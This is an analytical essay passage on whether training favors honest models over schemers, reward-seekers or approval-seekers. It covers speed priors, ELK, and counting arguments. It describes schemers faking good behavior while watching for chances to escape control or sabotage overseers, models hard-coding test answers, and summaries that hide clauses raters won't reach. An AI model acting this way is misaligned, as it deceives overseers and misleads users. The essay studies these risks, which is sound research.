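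Suppose the predictor simulates ten minutes of events at a cost of 1,000 units per minute. A robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond in minute 2, and in minute 9 the fake screen he put up rips, so a viewer learns of the theft. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone after 2,000 units of the predictor's work. The human simulator needs 9,000, because it has to find out whether the viewer will notice. (The units are invented. The robber and the ripped screen come from Christiano and his coauthors.)

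In the counterexample, the reporter learns to stop early for a bad reason. When each further variable takes a lot of computation, the reporter can save work by searching for an argument that settles the answer now. An honest reporter would stop when it could show that the diamond is safe. Another reporter might stop when it could show either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will believe it is. On training questions that people answer correctly, the second reporter gives the same answers as the first, sometimes sooner.

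Now a competent robber disables the camera in minute 1, so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At that point nobody can tell whether the theft will take place, but it is already certain that the viewer will see nothing wrong. The reporter with the looser rule answers at once that the diamond is safe, using 1,000 units of computation. If the theft comes in minute 3, an honest answer takes 3,000. The penalty relied on beliefs about an event forming after the event, and tampering reverses that order.

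Christiano and colleagues suggest that checking answers across different inputs could restore the translator's advantage. In their example, two break-ins are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A simulator reports tampering in that one alone, which looks odd when a person compares the two. To avoid detection, a dishonest reporter might have to check its answers against those for an exponentially large number of other inputs, and honesty might then take the least computation. The researchers suspect that some way of cheating would still exist. The checks depend mostly on what people can notice, so the computation needed to pass them might not grow with the predictor, and dishonesty would again take less computation than honesty once the predictor was large enough. They call this argument far from watertight. Overall, they judge that speed penalties give the translator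 a meaningful advantage but are not enough by themselves.

### The extra reasoning of a schemer

A speed penalty applies more naturally to a schemer, because a schemer needs reasoning that other models can skip. Carlsmith lists three kinds. The schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape human control, without falling for traps. If it also sabotages its overseers' work before escaping, it has to plan and conceal the sabotage.

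He expects the initial decision to be easy for a capable model. Checking looks harder to him, at least for models not far beyond human ability. He compares it to judging when to attempt a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control the news and regularly set traps. A schemer has to check enough to avoid getting caught without taking so much effort away from the task that its score drops. Sabotage is harder still. A spy on the Manhattan Project could seem loyal by behaving exactly like a loyal employee, but a saboteur could not. A schemer doesn't need to sabotage anything, though, and can behave like a reward-seeker until a clear opportunity comes.

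Carlsmith estimates only the computation needed for the initial decision. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that the decision takes at least ten of them, during which the model can't start on its task. That is about 0.1 percent of the computation. He estimated earlier that a simpler goal could save a schemer at most about 0.0001 percent of the parameters. He would find it strange if that saving mattered more than the extra computation.

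Comparing shares in this way assumes an exchange rate between parameters and steps, and other priors imply different rates. In Carlsmith's imaginary database of concepts, the schemer's smallest advantage was a pointer 7 bits shorter than the specified goal's. Suppose that schemer runs for 10,010 steps and a model with the specified goal runs for 10,000.

| Prior | Penalty for the ten extra steps | Odds |
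|---|---|---|
| Description length only | None | 128 to 1 for the schemer |
| Levin's cost | 0.0014 bits | About 128 to 1 for the schemer |
| Length plus 0.1 bits per step | 1 bit | 64 to 1 for the schemer |
| Length plus 1 bit per step | 10 bits | 8 to 1 against the schemer |

Under Levin's measure, which penalizes the logarithm of running time, the schemer would lose its 7-bit advantage only if it ran 128 times as long as its rival. This penalty can separate a simulated person from a lookup, since their running times may differ by a large factor, but a few extra steps of planning barely change it. Canceling the 7-bit advantage with ten extra steps would take a penalty of 0.7 bits per step, and canceling the 50 bits of Carlsmith's second estimate would take 5 bits per step.

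Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his calculation. A network might work out its strategy in parallel with the task, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it each time, though storing the conclusion saves time by adding description length. SGD might also keep the stored rule "do well in training" and remove the goal that produced it, since the rule alone earns the same reward. He adds that differences this small may be outweighed by noise in training and by choices such as how long a scratchpad the model gets or when training stops.

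He mentions one more disadvantage but doesn't rely on it. If two equally able people stacked bricks in a desert for a million years, he would bet on the one who loves stacking bricks over the one who does it for a distant payment. Similarly, a model whose tastes and habits all concern the task may do it better than one that reasons its way to the task from another goal.

A reward-seeker avoids all three kinds of extra reasoning because its goal is already a high score in the current episode. It still has to model the grader, which may take a lot of computation if the grader is a careful human rater but almost none if it is a ten-line test script. If the script checks only a few cases, code that returns the expected outputs for those cases passes just as a general solution does and takes less computation to produce. For tasks like these, a speed prior favors reward-seeking over the intended-value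 goal.

### A mix of speed and simplicity

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs that all perform well in training. The honest program stores a function that identifies a suitable goal for the current task, then pursues that goal. The simple deceptive program has the simplest possible goal and works out in every episode that it should behave as training requires, and how to do so. The fast deceptive program stores the honest program's function and a test for whether training is over, which might check whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published.

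The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so no mix of speed and simplicity favors it. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the choice between them depends on whether the prior penalizes storing a fact more than deriving it again each time. The post argues that derivation is usually penalized more, because a search has to consider several candidates before finding the right one, but it presents this as a vague intuition and invites others to test it.

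Levin's cost doesn't support the intuition. If the stored function takes 30 bits and the simplest goal takes 10 bits, the deceptive program can run about a million times as long as the honest one before it becomes less probable.

A hard limit on thinking time avoids this problem. The post proposes starting with very little computation per action and increasing it only until the model performs well. Any deceptive program solves the task the same way as the honest one but also reasons about training, so it needs more time. At the smallest sufficient limit, only the honest program has enough. This fails if the model keeps a memory between episodes, because it can then spread its planning over all of them.

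Even if the procedure worked, it would exclude only schemers. The "honest" program pursues a proxy for the training objective that may go wrong outside training, and that proxy could be rater approval.

### What a strong preference for speed costs

Hubinger's main objection is that developers won't want a prior that strongly favors speed. His example is a program that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls in the training data mostly hit their near neighbors, the simplest program checks every pair for collisions, because restricting the check takes extra code. The fastest program checks only neighbors, and it fails once the balls mix. Hubinger acknowledges that a more varied training set that includes mixing would correct this.

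He also draws on double descent, in which error on new data falls as networks grow, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* shows such a curve for language models trained to translate. On his reading, a speed prior would choose the smallest network that fits the data, which is the one at the peak in error. He concludes that real data follow a simplicity prior, and that developers will move away from speed as they seek better generalization.

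This evidence concerns circuit size more than depth. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth is compatible with good performance. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the curve is not evidence about speed at all, because the experiments vary the network's width, and networks of the same depth take roughly the same time to run. The commenter is right if "speed" means the number of sequential steps, but Hubinger's reading stands if it means total arithmetic, because a wider network does more of it.

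Hubinger gives one reason to expect that speed and ability are compatible. Human brains have a lot of memory and run slowly in sequence, so they can store facts easily but need a lot of time for long chains of computation. If that amounts to a prior that favors speed, such a prior allows considerable competence. On balance, he thinks that a shift toward speed would probably increase safety, but he isn't sure it is worth the possible loss in performance.

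### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

The hope that efficient computation rules out deception predates these proposals. Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it could not, because if a daemon reasons to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion and omit the reasoning.

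This is hard to prove. The natural method is to show how to turn any circuit with a daemon into a smaller one without it. But the daemon could be cryptographically scrambled through the whole circuit, so that no efficient procedure could separate its reasoning from the useful work. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost every realistic learning method has a strong simplicity prior, but he hoped answering it would produce useful concepts.

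Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that they probably are, because a small circuit may itself do machine learning. Suppose the smallest circuit for a certain set of tasks searches for a good policy and then runs it, and on one task the search finds a deceptive policy. A single task can combine the whole set by starting the agent in one of them at random. The smallest circuit that does well on average in this combined task is the same searching circuit, so it behaves deceptively whenever the bad task is drawn. The size penalty applies to the searching circuit, not to the policies it finds. Hubinger expects fast searches to favor simple programs because they are easy to find, and he thinks simple programs are likely to be deceptive.

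Commenters questioned the assumption that the smallest circuit would search at all. One argued that people use learning when they can't write down the answer, and that a circuit optimized without limit would contain the answers or good rules of thumb for finding them. Hubinger replied that which circuit is smaller depends on the number of tasks. For example, using figures that are not his, if each stored answer takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, storing answers takes fewer gates only when there are fewer than 1,000 tasks. He also noted that a lookup table may be fast but is rarely a minimal circuit. Another commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property, so the argument depends on whether fast learners actually find deceptive policies.

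Hubinger wrote in 2024 that he no longer thought a circuit prior might rule out schemers. These priors still have a narrower use. A size penalty directly affects how a model chooses its answers if the model mostly applies what it learned in training, but it has little effect on the aims of new strategies the model learns while it works.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

Nora Belrose, one of the researchers who estimated volumes around trained networks, objects to this line of argument. In a 2024 exchange with Hubinger, she wrote that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths. In her view, neither speed priors nor circuit priors therefore apply. Hubinger answered that restricting the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size is trivial and that he usually does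 so, and Belrose asked to see an example.

A penalty on circuit size still applies in a fixed network, because smaller circuits take up more volume in weight space, provided the unused parts can vary without changing the output. In the invented 100-bit network from the first section, for example, shorter programs left more weights free.

Time is different because a 100-layer network takes equally long to run whether its algorithm needs six layers or sixty. Hubinger's talk similarly describes speed in machine learning as traditionally a hard cap rather than a gradual preference. A cap excludes algorithms that don't fit, but it doesn't directly favor the faster of two that do.

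Speed can still matter indirectly if the task needs every layer, because layers used to predict the rater are then unavailable for the lease. Carlsmith's 0.1 percent matters only in that case. An easier task leaves spare layers, and a schemer could plan in them without lowering its score.

A depth cap also affects which methods a network can use. For example, checking whether a string of 1,024 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones takes 1,023 sequential steps from left to right, far more than 100 layers allow, but only ten rounds if the network combines neighbors in pairs. A network with limited depth has to find a parallel method like this or approximate the answer. Likewise, it couldn't simulate a rater reading a ninety-page lease line by line within a single pass, but it could learn that raters like short, cheerful summaries, which takes very little depth. The cap therefore excludes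 the detailed human simulator that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, but not a crude approval-seeker, which would need some other advantage to offset its lower accuracy.

Designers could try to let training adjust the running time. A comment on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggested giving the network a chance of halting at each round of computation and weighting each round's output by that probability. A reply objected that later rounds might produce larger outputs to compensate, so the weighting might not enforce a preference for speed. It is unclear whether they could do this easily, since all the rounds share the same weights.

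### Charging for reasoning tokens

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning varies between requests. A model with 100 layers that writes 2,000 tokens can run up to 200,000 layers in sequence. Belrose's objection still holds for each token, but not for the whole answer, because the model's weights influence how long the answer takes to compute. A developer can also penalize longer answers by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every token.

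Suppose training subtracts 0.0001 points per token on a task worth 1 point, and a reward-seeking model spends 200 tokens on each task working out how the grader will score it. This reasoning lowers its score by 0.02 points per task. If knowing the grader gains the model half a point on one task in 50, the average gain is 0.01 points, so the reasoning lowers its net reward. If the same gain comes on one task in ten, the average is 0.05 points and the reasoning raises its net reward. When the goals would otherwise score the same, any per-token penalty favors the one that needs fewer tokens. Unlike a prior, the penalty becomes part of the training signal, so its effect accumulates with every further task.

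Hubinger suggested in his talk that written reasoning could create a preference for speed on average, because the model benefits from reasoning as briefly as it can on each input. He thought this might make a model honest on easy inputs, where deceptive planning would be unnecessary work. On hard inputs, which require long reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to perform well, so he expected a model that deceives on some inputs and not others. He also warned against relying on the written reasoning to see what the model is computing, since each pass through the network can contain reasoning that never appears in the text.

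That limits what a penalty on tokens can achieve. A model trained to write less might stop considering the grader, or it might learn a reflex that produces the same behavior without any written reasoning about the grader. Such a reflex is the stored conclusion that Carlsmith describes, and developers who rely on reading the model's reasoning would lose their evidence of it.

Penalizing token use can also favor the wrong goal. An intended-value assistant has to read all ninety pages of the lease to find the penalty clause on page 70. An approval-seeking assistant that knows the rater has ten minutes can skim the opening and write a cheerful summary. If both summaries get the same mark, approval-seeking earns more reward because it uses fewer tokens. The translator had an advantage in the vault example because the answer was already computed, but here the honest assistant has to compute it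 first.

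## The view that training data and path outweigh the prior

The comparisons so far mostly assume that the competing goals fit the training data equally well. Some researchers think such ties are rare, because people and test scripts make mistakes when they score a model, and a capable model can learn to predict those mistakes. Over a large dataset, even a small difference in fit can outweigh the prior. Other researchers think that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how probable each goal was before training.

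### The effect of one predictable mistake

Christiano argued that predictable mistakes in the training answers are one reason to expect a human simulator. The invented numbers from the first section illustrate how few mistakes it can take. The intended-value goal came first under the prior that penalizes both length and running time. Suppose the training data now includes one bad rating, in which a rater skims a long lease and gives top marks to a summary that leaves out the penalty clause. Approval-seeking and reward-seeking predict this mark with near certainty because both model the rater well. The intended-value goal predicts a low mark and gives a high one a probability of only 1/16, to allow for slips.

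The intended-value goal therefore fits this rating 16 times worse than its rivals do, which costs it log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

| Goal | Bits before the mistake | Probability | Bits after the mistake | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 38 | 18% | 38 | 57% |
| Approval-seeking | 39 | 9% | 39 | 29% |
| Intended-value | 36 | 73% | 40 | 14% |

A single mistake moves the intended-value goal from first place to last. In general,

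errors needed = prior lead in bits ÷ bits lost per error

The next table applies this formula to leads of different sizes, rounding up to whole errors.

| Prior lead of the intended-value goal | Errors needed at 1 bit each | At 4 bits each | At 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 bits | 50 | 13 | 5 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 250 | 100 |

Only predictable errors give a model of the rater an advantage. If raters make errors at random, the model cannot predict which ratings will be wrong, so it also gives each error a probability of 1/16 and gains nothing. If it correctly gives a particular rating an even chance of being wrong, it gains 3 bits when the error occurs.

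Allowing for mistakes also lowers the probability of each correct rating under the intended-value goal from 1 to 15/16, which adds a small loss. If one rating in 16 is a predictable mistake, the average loss is about 0.34 bits per rating, or 340 bits over a thousand ratings. A smaller allowance would reduce the loss on correct ratings but increase it on wrong ones, to about 10 bits each with an allowance of one in a thousand.

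The intended-value goal could also acquire an exception. If "skip clauses that a hurried rater won't reach" takes 40 bits to describe, avoiding ten mistakes at 4 bits each is enough to offset the added length. The resulting model hides those clauses and is honest about everything else. If raters have many different blind spots, the goal needs more bits because each blind spot requires its own exception, while an approval-seeker can predict them all from one model of the rater.

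These figures assume that training works like an ideal learner that counts every bit. A thousand predictable mistakes among a million ratings add up to 4,000 bits, but they change the average loss by only 0.004 bits per rating, and SGD might finish before the network learns to exploit them. The network must also be capable enough to predict the mistakes, which it may not be early in training, so the intended-value goal's disadvantage can grow as the network improves.

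### Dropping doubtful labels

A rating that the developer discards does not change the odds, just like a lease that every goal handles correctly. If the developer notices that nobody could have read ninety pages in ten minutes and discards the rating, the totals return to 38, 39 and 36. Letting raters abstain when they are unsure has the same effect.

Christiano would have raters compare two answers and judge only when one is unambiguously worse. He has also considered labeling each question twice, once quickly and once more carefully, and keeping only the questions where both answers match exactly. Any predictable disagreement that remains would favor the model that predicts the labelers.

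The labels can contain errors, as long as the model can't recognize them. In Christiano's example, a person counting the chairs in a room misses one that is hidden from view, and a more careful check of a video doesn't reveal it either. If the model doesn't know about the chair, its honest answer is the same wrong number, so the label doesn't favor either goal.

Discarding doubtful labels can make the intended-value goal fit the data as well as its rivals, but not better. Under the pure description-length prior from the first section, reward-seeking would still be 97 percent probable after the developer had removed every mistake. To favor honesty, the developer has to add the kind of tie-breaking question that Christiano proposed, such as leases that ordinary raters misjudge and a careful lawyer marks correctly. Twenty of those, at 4 bits each, would count 80 bits against a model that predicts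 ordinary raters. They would count nothing against a model that predicts the lawyer or one that seeks whatever score training uses, so the choice between honesty and these more sophisticated rivals would still depend on the prior.

### Cotra's argument about imperfect feedback

Ajeya Cotra, a coauthor of the vault report, doubts that developers could ever remove every exploitable mistake. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to maximize reward on a wide range of tasks that people score. She assumes that this training makes Alex a capable scientist, and that Magma moves as fast as it can and takes only the obvious safety measures.

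She expects such training to favor "playing the training game", which means making one's behavior look as good as possible to the people in charge while knowingly ignoring their intentions whenever that earns more reward. Approval-seekers, reward-seekers and schemers all fit this description. She gives the example of a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it discovered that the earth goes around the sun, it would get more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Modern raters presumably have false beliefs too. People also tend to underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people, so a plan that causes such harms can score better than a safer one.

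Cotra argues that the usual remedies change how Alex plays the training game but don't stop it from playing. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex has a reason to learn what misleads thoughtful raters. If Magma sets up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave and punishes it when it does, Alex has a reason to learn to recognize those situations. Honesty can do as well as playing the game only if Alex could never see, in any training situation, that dishonesty would earn more reward. Even then, she suspects that playing the game is more likely, though she doesn't argue for this.

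Some people hope that training will prefer honesty because it is a simple strategy, even if it earns somewhat less reward. Cotra thinks it is dangerous to rely on deep learning being strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more. The strength of this argument depends on how much more reward dishonesty earns. SGD will probably find dishonesty if it earns more on one task in ten, but if it does so on only one in a million, the average gain may be too small to overcome even a modest prior advantage for honesty.

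Her argument also leaves the choice of goal open. She thinks even a benevolent Alex would have to play the training game, because otherwise training would push it away from acting on its benevolence. A drive to help people would raise reward early in training, but so would curiosity, a drive to finish tasks quickly, or drives that no human would recognize. All of them could eventually lead to the same behavior in the lab. She concludes that which of them survives as a long-term goal probably depends on the priors or biases of gradient descent, and she thinks these are unlikely to favor the drive to help people.

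### Human values as a simple concept

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) describes how training could yield the intended-value goal even though another goal fits the data better. He accepts that data on what people want are only a proxy for what they actually want, so a model of the process that produced the data will always fit at least as well as a model of human values. But a network may never learn the better-fitting model if its world model already contains a simple concept of human values and the data are too noisy to reveal the difference.

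Wentworth expects such a concept to exist because networks that learn to predict images often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as the activity of one neuron. He explains this with what he calls natural abstractions. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have almost no predictable effect on anything far away, but knowing that it is a tree tells you a good deal about other trees. A network with limited capacity therefore does better to store that summary. He thinks "human" is a similar summary, and that it includes values much as "tree" includes branching patterns.

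Training on human feedback then needs data good enough to show that human values are a useful guide to the ratings, but bad enough that the network can't work out how the raters actually behave. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

The range of ratings over which human values are the most probable goal depends on how many bits each goal takes to specify and how many it loses as ratings accumulate. As an invented example, suppose human values take 50 bits less to specify than a detailed model of the raters, and one rating in a thousand contains a predictable mistake, on which the intended-value goal loses 4 bits. Its lead then lasts for 12,500 ratings. Suppose also that a crude goal such as "sound cheerful" is 30 bits shorter than human values but loses 0.1 bits per rating. It is ruled out after 300 ratings, so human values are the most probable goal between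 300 and 12,500 ratings. If the mistakes were harder to predict and the intended-value goal lost only 1 bit on each, the upper end would move to 50,000. If human values took no fewer bits than the model of the raters, there would be no such range.

The weak point is that this lead may be small. A world model that contains human values probably also contains what people say about their values, and what various groups would praise or condemn. These concepts may be just as simple as the values themselves, and they match the ratings better. An approval-seeking goal could use one of them without modeling the raters in detail. The intended-value goal would then have little or no lead to offset the mistakes in the ratings.

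Wentworth put the chance of success at about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He gave a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, a 10 to 20 percent chance that training on feedback makes that representation the goal. He also thinks most objectives people use are so poor that a little data is enough to distinguish them from human values. Developers might find a better objective by trying several and keeping the models that seem to behave well, but this would also select models that only look good. He has since clarified that his claim about natural abstractions concerns the things people value. He now gives that claim at least an 85 percent chance of being true, but is undecided about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

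### Does the path matter?

Both the priors and the error counts compare finished models. If training depends heavily on its early steps, it could produce a goal because that goal was easy to reach, even if it was neither the most probable under the prior nor quite the best fit to the data. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two extreme cases. With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, so comparing priors makes sense. With high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models. The outcome then depends on how many changes separate the starting network from each goal and how much each change improves the score.

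Hubinger finds evidence both that the path of training matters (high path dependence) and that it matters little (low path dependence). When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, some of the resulting models performed almost identically on related tests and others very differently. Reinforcement learning can also succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same setup. Evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which networks learning arithmetic sometimes do poorly on new problems for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD behaves similarly to random sampling, which also suggests that the path matters little. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but noted that real training could lie anywhere in between.

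In his high-path-dependence story, a network starts with rough proxies for what training rewards, such as moving right when the reward is for getting the coin. As it trains, it learns more about the world, including how its own training works. Eventually its world model represents the training objective more accurately than its proxies do, and SGD can raise the score by connecting that knowledge to the network's actions.

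One way to make the connection is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the objective, but SGD has to refine the pointer through many small corrections, each of which adds less to the score than the last. Another way is to extend the proxies into long-term goals. For example, a model that wants coins forever becomes a schemer once it understands its training. Hubinger thinks extending the proxies takes a short, simple change and immediately makes full use of what the model knows. SGD then stops changing the goal, because every long-term goal leads to the same score.

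If the proxies become perfect before the model understands its training, the model has nothing to gain from scheming and the intended goal is stable. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for a complicated objective, because improving the proxies brings diminishing returns and SGD can improve performance more by also improving the world model.

### The nearest goal that scores well

Carlsmith calls a related possibility the "nearest max-reward goal" story. If a model understands training but its current goal doesn't earn the highest reward, SGD may move it to the closest goal that does. Since a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be close by. But a goal that doesn't motivate scheming could be closer, and SGD can only make small changes, so each step toward scheming would have to raise reward. For example, a slightly longer time horizon might bring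 no benefit until it is long enough to make scheming worthwhile.

Carlsmith also doubts that the schemer's goal would stay fixed. SGD may favor simpler goals, and the model's goals and abilities may be intertwined habits that training keeps adjusting together. He notes that before a model understands its training, long-term goals are a disadvantage whenever they lead it to give up reward in the current episode. Overall, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a somewhat better than human-level model that has coherent goals, understands its situation and has learned through standard methods on long, varied tasks.

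The distance to a goal matters for approval-seeking too. Suppose an assistant has learned to summarize short leases honestly, and its training moves on to long ones. If the network already predicts raters well, a small change that gives those predictions more influence over its answers could raise its ratings immediately. Training can therefore move the assistant away from the honest goal it learned first, as long as the raters keep making mistakes it can predict.

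### Learning the intended goal first

Hubinger's story requires the model to have a wrong goal before it understands what its designers want. For a model that begins by predicting text, the reverse order may be more likely. It already has concepts of following instructions and respecting ethical limits when further training begins, and developers can describe what they want in the prompt. SGD can then use these concepts directly instead of building a crude proxy.

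A model's concepts can be flawed without making it a schemer. If its goal is its own best understanding of "follow instructions within ethical limits", it has no separate idea of what its designers want, so it cannot pretend. When a flaw in that understanding lowers its score, training corrects the understanding and the goal together. If a model instead wants paperclips, training can improve its idea of what its designers want without changing that desire.

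Gradient descent may not produce the other ingredients of scheming either. Long-term goals and knowledge of its own training help a model scheme only if it has both, so a small increase in one without the other gains no reward through scheming. Ordinary training also scores one episode at a time, so a model that gives up reward now for an advantage years later should score worse.

Situational awareness and long-term goals could each still develop for other reasons. Hubinger points out that language models learn a lot about machine learning from research papers, and that a model needs some understanding of its own situation to act in the world. Carlsmith expects developers to want models that pursue long-term objectives, and to train models to do so. If both develop before the intended goal is firmly in place, training could favor the final step to scheming.

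A head start for the intended goal also offers much less protection against the other two rivals. Training moves the model's understanding toward the ratings, including the raters' mistakes. If raters reward summaries that stop before page 70, the same training that corrects a flawed concept of helpfulness will also teach the model to leave out the clause. The model may end up with an honest goal with a few exceptions or, if there are many mistakes, a general preference for what raters will like. An early lead is therefore most secure when the developer has removed the predictable mistakes from the ratings.

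### What selection leaves open

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combine some of these ideas in their behavioral selection model. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever drives its choice of actions. In this model, the patterns most likely to control the finished system are those whose actions during training cause training to keep them.

A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want to be selected or want something closely connected to selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected so that they can gain power later. Kludges are sets of narrower drives that happen to score well on the training tasks, such as drives to hard-code test answers or flatter the user. The honest assistant that has learned a long list of exceptions would be a kludge.

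If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three kinds behave that way throughout training. They would all exploit a faulty grader, so an intended-value goal that refuses to do so loses to them wherever an exploit is available. Selection cannot separate the three, though. In the worked example, the bad lease rating reduced the probability of the intended-value goal to 14 percent, but it left reward-seeking twice as probable as approval-seeking, a ratio that came entirely from reward-seeking's 1-bit lead in the prior.

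After training, a competent reward-seeker could find new ways to get reward as it becomes more powerful, including manipulating people or taking control of the grader. According to the post, a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. Either kind of motive could produce the same test exploit, so seeing a model exploit its tests doesn't show how dangerous it would be.

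Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its motives. The post's author agrees and writes that such reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The author also expects motives to keep changing after release once AIs can remember more, communicate with one another and direct their own learning, much as culture changes what people want. For example, a lease-reading assistant could spread approval-seeking behavior without any change to its weights by leaving other copies a note that raters never look past page 20.

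## What counting arguments and their critics each assume

When several motives earn the same reward, one way to guess which one training will produce is to count the possible models that have each motive and assume the most common motive is the most likely. This is called a counting argument, and the best-known example concerns schemers. The dispute over that example is largely about priors, because a count gives a probability only after someone decides how much weight each model gets.

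### Two ways to count schemers

Carlsmith gives a strict and a hazy version of the counting argument. In the strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, such as doing the task well or pleasing the grader. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as its goal extends beyond the current episode and performing well now helps it get what it wants later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, and other things being equal, SGD should select a schemer.

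The last step requires a uniform prior over goals. Suppose that 1,000 long-term goals would lead to scheming and that three other goals earn the same reward. If training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, the chance of a schemer is 1,000 in 1,003, or 99.7 percent. If each of the three is instead 10,000 times as likely as each long-term goal, the chance is about 3 percent.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of the counting argument, because SGD may favor one group of models. In his hazy version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but it accounts for a good part of his credence in scheming. He also warns that comparing the number of goals can mislead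 if it neglects how strongly training selects among them. The hazy version doesn't specify what to count or how to weight it, so it gives no particular probability, but it is a reason not to dismiss schemers when we know little about SGD's preferences.

### The same argument about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to Carlsmith in 2024 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the AI Optimists blog. They constructed a parallel argument for the false conclusion that SGD should select a network that overfits, meaning one that fits the training examples without learning the pattern behind them. In this argument, a network that generalizes has to answer new problems correctly, while one that overfits can answer them in any way, so more of the possible networks overfit.

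Their example, from work by Caballero and colleagues in 2022, is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible mappings from problems to answers, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trains on 992 problems, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 mappings that answer all of them correctly.

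A function drawn at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that get more than half right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Working with logarithms gives a rough figure of one in 10^185,000,000. Yet real networks trained on this task generalize.

The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those generalize badly. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, if developers adjust the initial weights and learning rate to suit the width. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does not even roughly sample uniformly from the functions a network can compute that fit the training data.

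Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and generalize badly, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids those functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In one plot, all of them scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50, while ordinary SGD reached 98.5 percent. The bad networks were usually close in weight space to the good ones, so SGD could have reached a bad network but didn't. The experiment doesn't measure how much of weight space the bad networks occupy.

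The parallel argument assumes a uniform prior over input-output functions, whereas Carlsmith's strict argument assumes a uniform prior over goals. The failure of the parallel argument is strong evidence against the uniform prior over functions, but it counts against the uniform prior over goals only if both priors fail for the same reason. Belrose and Pope think both fail because they rely on the principle of indifference.

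### Equal chances for every possibility

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any of them. It works for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people design dice to land on each face equally often. A falling die also rotates in three dimensions, and a uniform prior over its final orientation would imply that it often comes to rest on a corner. Dividing the possibilities only into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

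A forum post from May 2026 illustrates the problem with a geometric puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method of choosing:

- If you choose two random points on the circumference, the second has to land on the third of the circle opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.
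- If you choose a random distance from the center along a radius, the distance has to be less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- If you choose a random midpoint inside the circle, it has to fall within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, so the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The post compares a count of goals to a map projection. Some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and describing complicated minds by their goals alone may distort proportions in the same way.

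A commenter replied that real training has a definite space of outcomes, and that goals friendly to people make up a tiny share of almost any such space unless someone builds specific information into it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author argued by example that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, yet a suitable selection process can reliably produce legs. The author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but considers them weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

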